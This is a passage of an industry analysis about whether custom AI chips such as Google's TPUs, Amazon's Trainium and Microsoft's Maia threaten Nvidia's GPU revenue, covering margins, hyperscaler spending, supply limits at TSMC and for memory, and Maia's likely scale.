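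Nvidia's results up to October 2026 showed little sign of discounts. Its gross margin was 75.0% in each of the two quarters from February to July and 74.8% in the next, up from 73.4% a year earlier. But Nvidia forecasts a margin of 71% to 72% for the current quarter. A fall that large would require price cuts of about 12% if costs stayed the same, or a cost increase of about 13% if prices did. Rising costs are a likely explanation because memory has become much more expensive, but the margin alone doesn't show whether costs or prices are responsible.

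### Why Nvidia's revenue can grow anyway

The main counterargument is that demand for AI computing is growing faster than custom chips can replace GPUs. Alphabet expects capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and "meaningfully more" in 2027. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said that AWS customers take up new capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it. During such a shortage, a new Trainium or Maia chip usually adds to the supply of computing rather than replacing a GPU sale.

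A simple example shows how Nvidia can lose share while its revenue rises:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total market | $100 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Nvidia's share | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Nvidia's revenue | $80 billion | $130 billion | $121 billion |
| Everyone else's revenue | $20 billion | $70 billion | $99 billion |

In year 2, Nvidia loses 15 percentage points of share, but its revenue rises by 63% because the market doubles. Its revenue would shrink only if its share fell below 40%. In year 3, the market grows by only 10%, so a smaller loss of share cuts Nvidia's revenue by 7%.

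The real market in 2026 looks much more like year 2. Nvidia could therefore be losing share even as its revenue grows, and a loss of share doesn't mean that its business is in trouble. If the market doubled again while Nvidia's revenue grew by the 75% it expects, its share would fall by an eighth, for example from 65% to about 57%. The risk to Nvidia is that demand slows after its largest customers have become able to do much of their work without its GPUs. They would then probably keep their own chips busy first, since they have already paid for the design and software, and cut their GPU orders.

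For now, even the companies with the best alternatives are buying from Nvidia. Google Cloud and Azure are receiving its Vera Rubin systems, according to secwatch.observer. Anthropic has access to Trainium and TPUs at very large scale, but still agreed to pay SpaceX up to $45 billion to use Nvidia GPUs.

### Competition for TSMC's capacity and memory

Companies that design their own chips face the same supply limits as Nvidia. TSMC makes Maia, Trainium and the TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and all of them need HBM from a few memory makers. When these suppliers are sold out, capacity used for one chip is unavailable for another, so market share depends on who reserved capacity as well as which chip buyers prefer.

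Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. Its production costs that quarter were about $29 billion, so the commitments would cover more than three years at the current rate, or a little under two if sales grow as Nvidia expects. With so much supply reserved, smaller programs may have trouble getting enough capacity at a good price. But Google and Amazon are also very large buyers. Alphabet, Google's parent, has $924.4 billion in purchase commitments, although these also cover things like electricity and video rights.

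Memory is expensive for everyone. Tunguz reports that Amazon raised its planned 2026 capital spending from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher memory costs. A custom chip can use somewhat less memory. Maia 200 has a quarter less HBM than Nvidia's B300 but about the same peak FP8 rate, though matching that rate helps it much less in decode than in prefill.

The sales figures are weaker evidence for both sides because chip supply was limited. If TSMC and the memory makers could have produced more, Nvidia might have sold more GPUs, and Google and Amazon might have installed more of their own chips. Market shares therefore don't reliably show which chips buyers would choose if supply were unlimited.

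### Microsoft's place in this market

Microsoft started making custom chips later than Google and Amazon and is well behind them. Maia 200 has no known outside customer. Epoch AI leaves Maia out of its estimates of computing power, noting that Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. A full cluster of 6,144 Maia 200s would add only about 16,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

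Maia 300 could change this. If its FP8 rate is half its estimated FP4 rate, as on Maia 200, each chip would provide about as much computing power as 3.5 H100s. A million Maia 300s would provide twice the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even 300,000 would give Microsoft the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, still a large addition for one company.

The effect on Nvidia would be modest in either case. Maia 300's estimated FP4 rate is close to the B300's, so the calculation here assumes each one replaces a B300 at the illustrative price of $40,000 used earlier. A million Maia 300s would then cost Nvidia $40 billion in sales, or about 5% of the $740 billion it expects in its next fiscal year, and 300,000 would cost it less than 2%. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Nvidia could sell many of those GPUs to other customers while demand exceeds supply.

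Microsoft still needs GPUs from Nvidia and AMD for training and for Azure customers who depend on CUDA, but Maia could help it negotiate lower prices. For example, a 10% discount on $60 billion of GPUs would save $6 billion, which could pay for a chip program several times over. Microsoft has not said whether Maia has helped it get such a discount.
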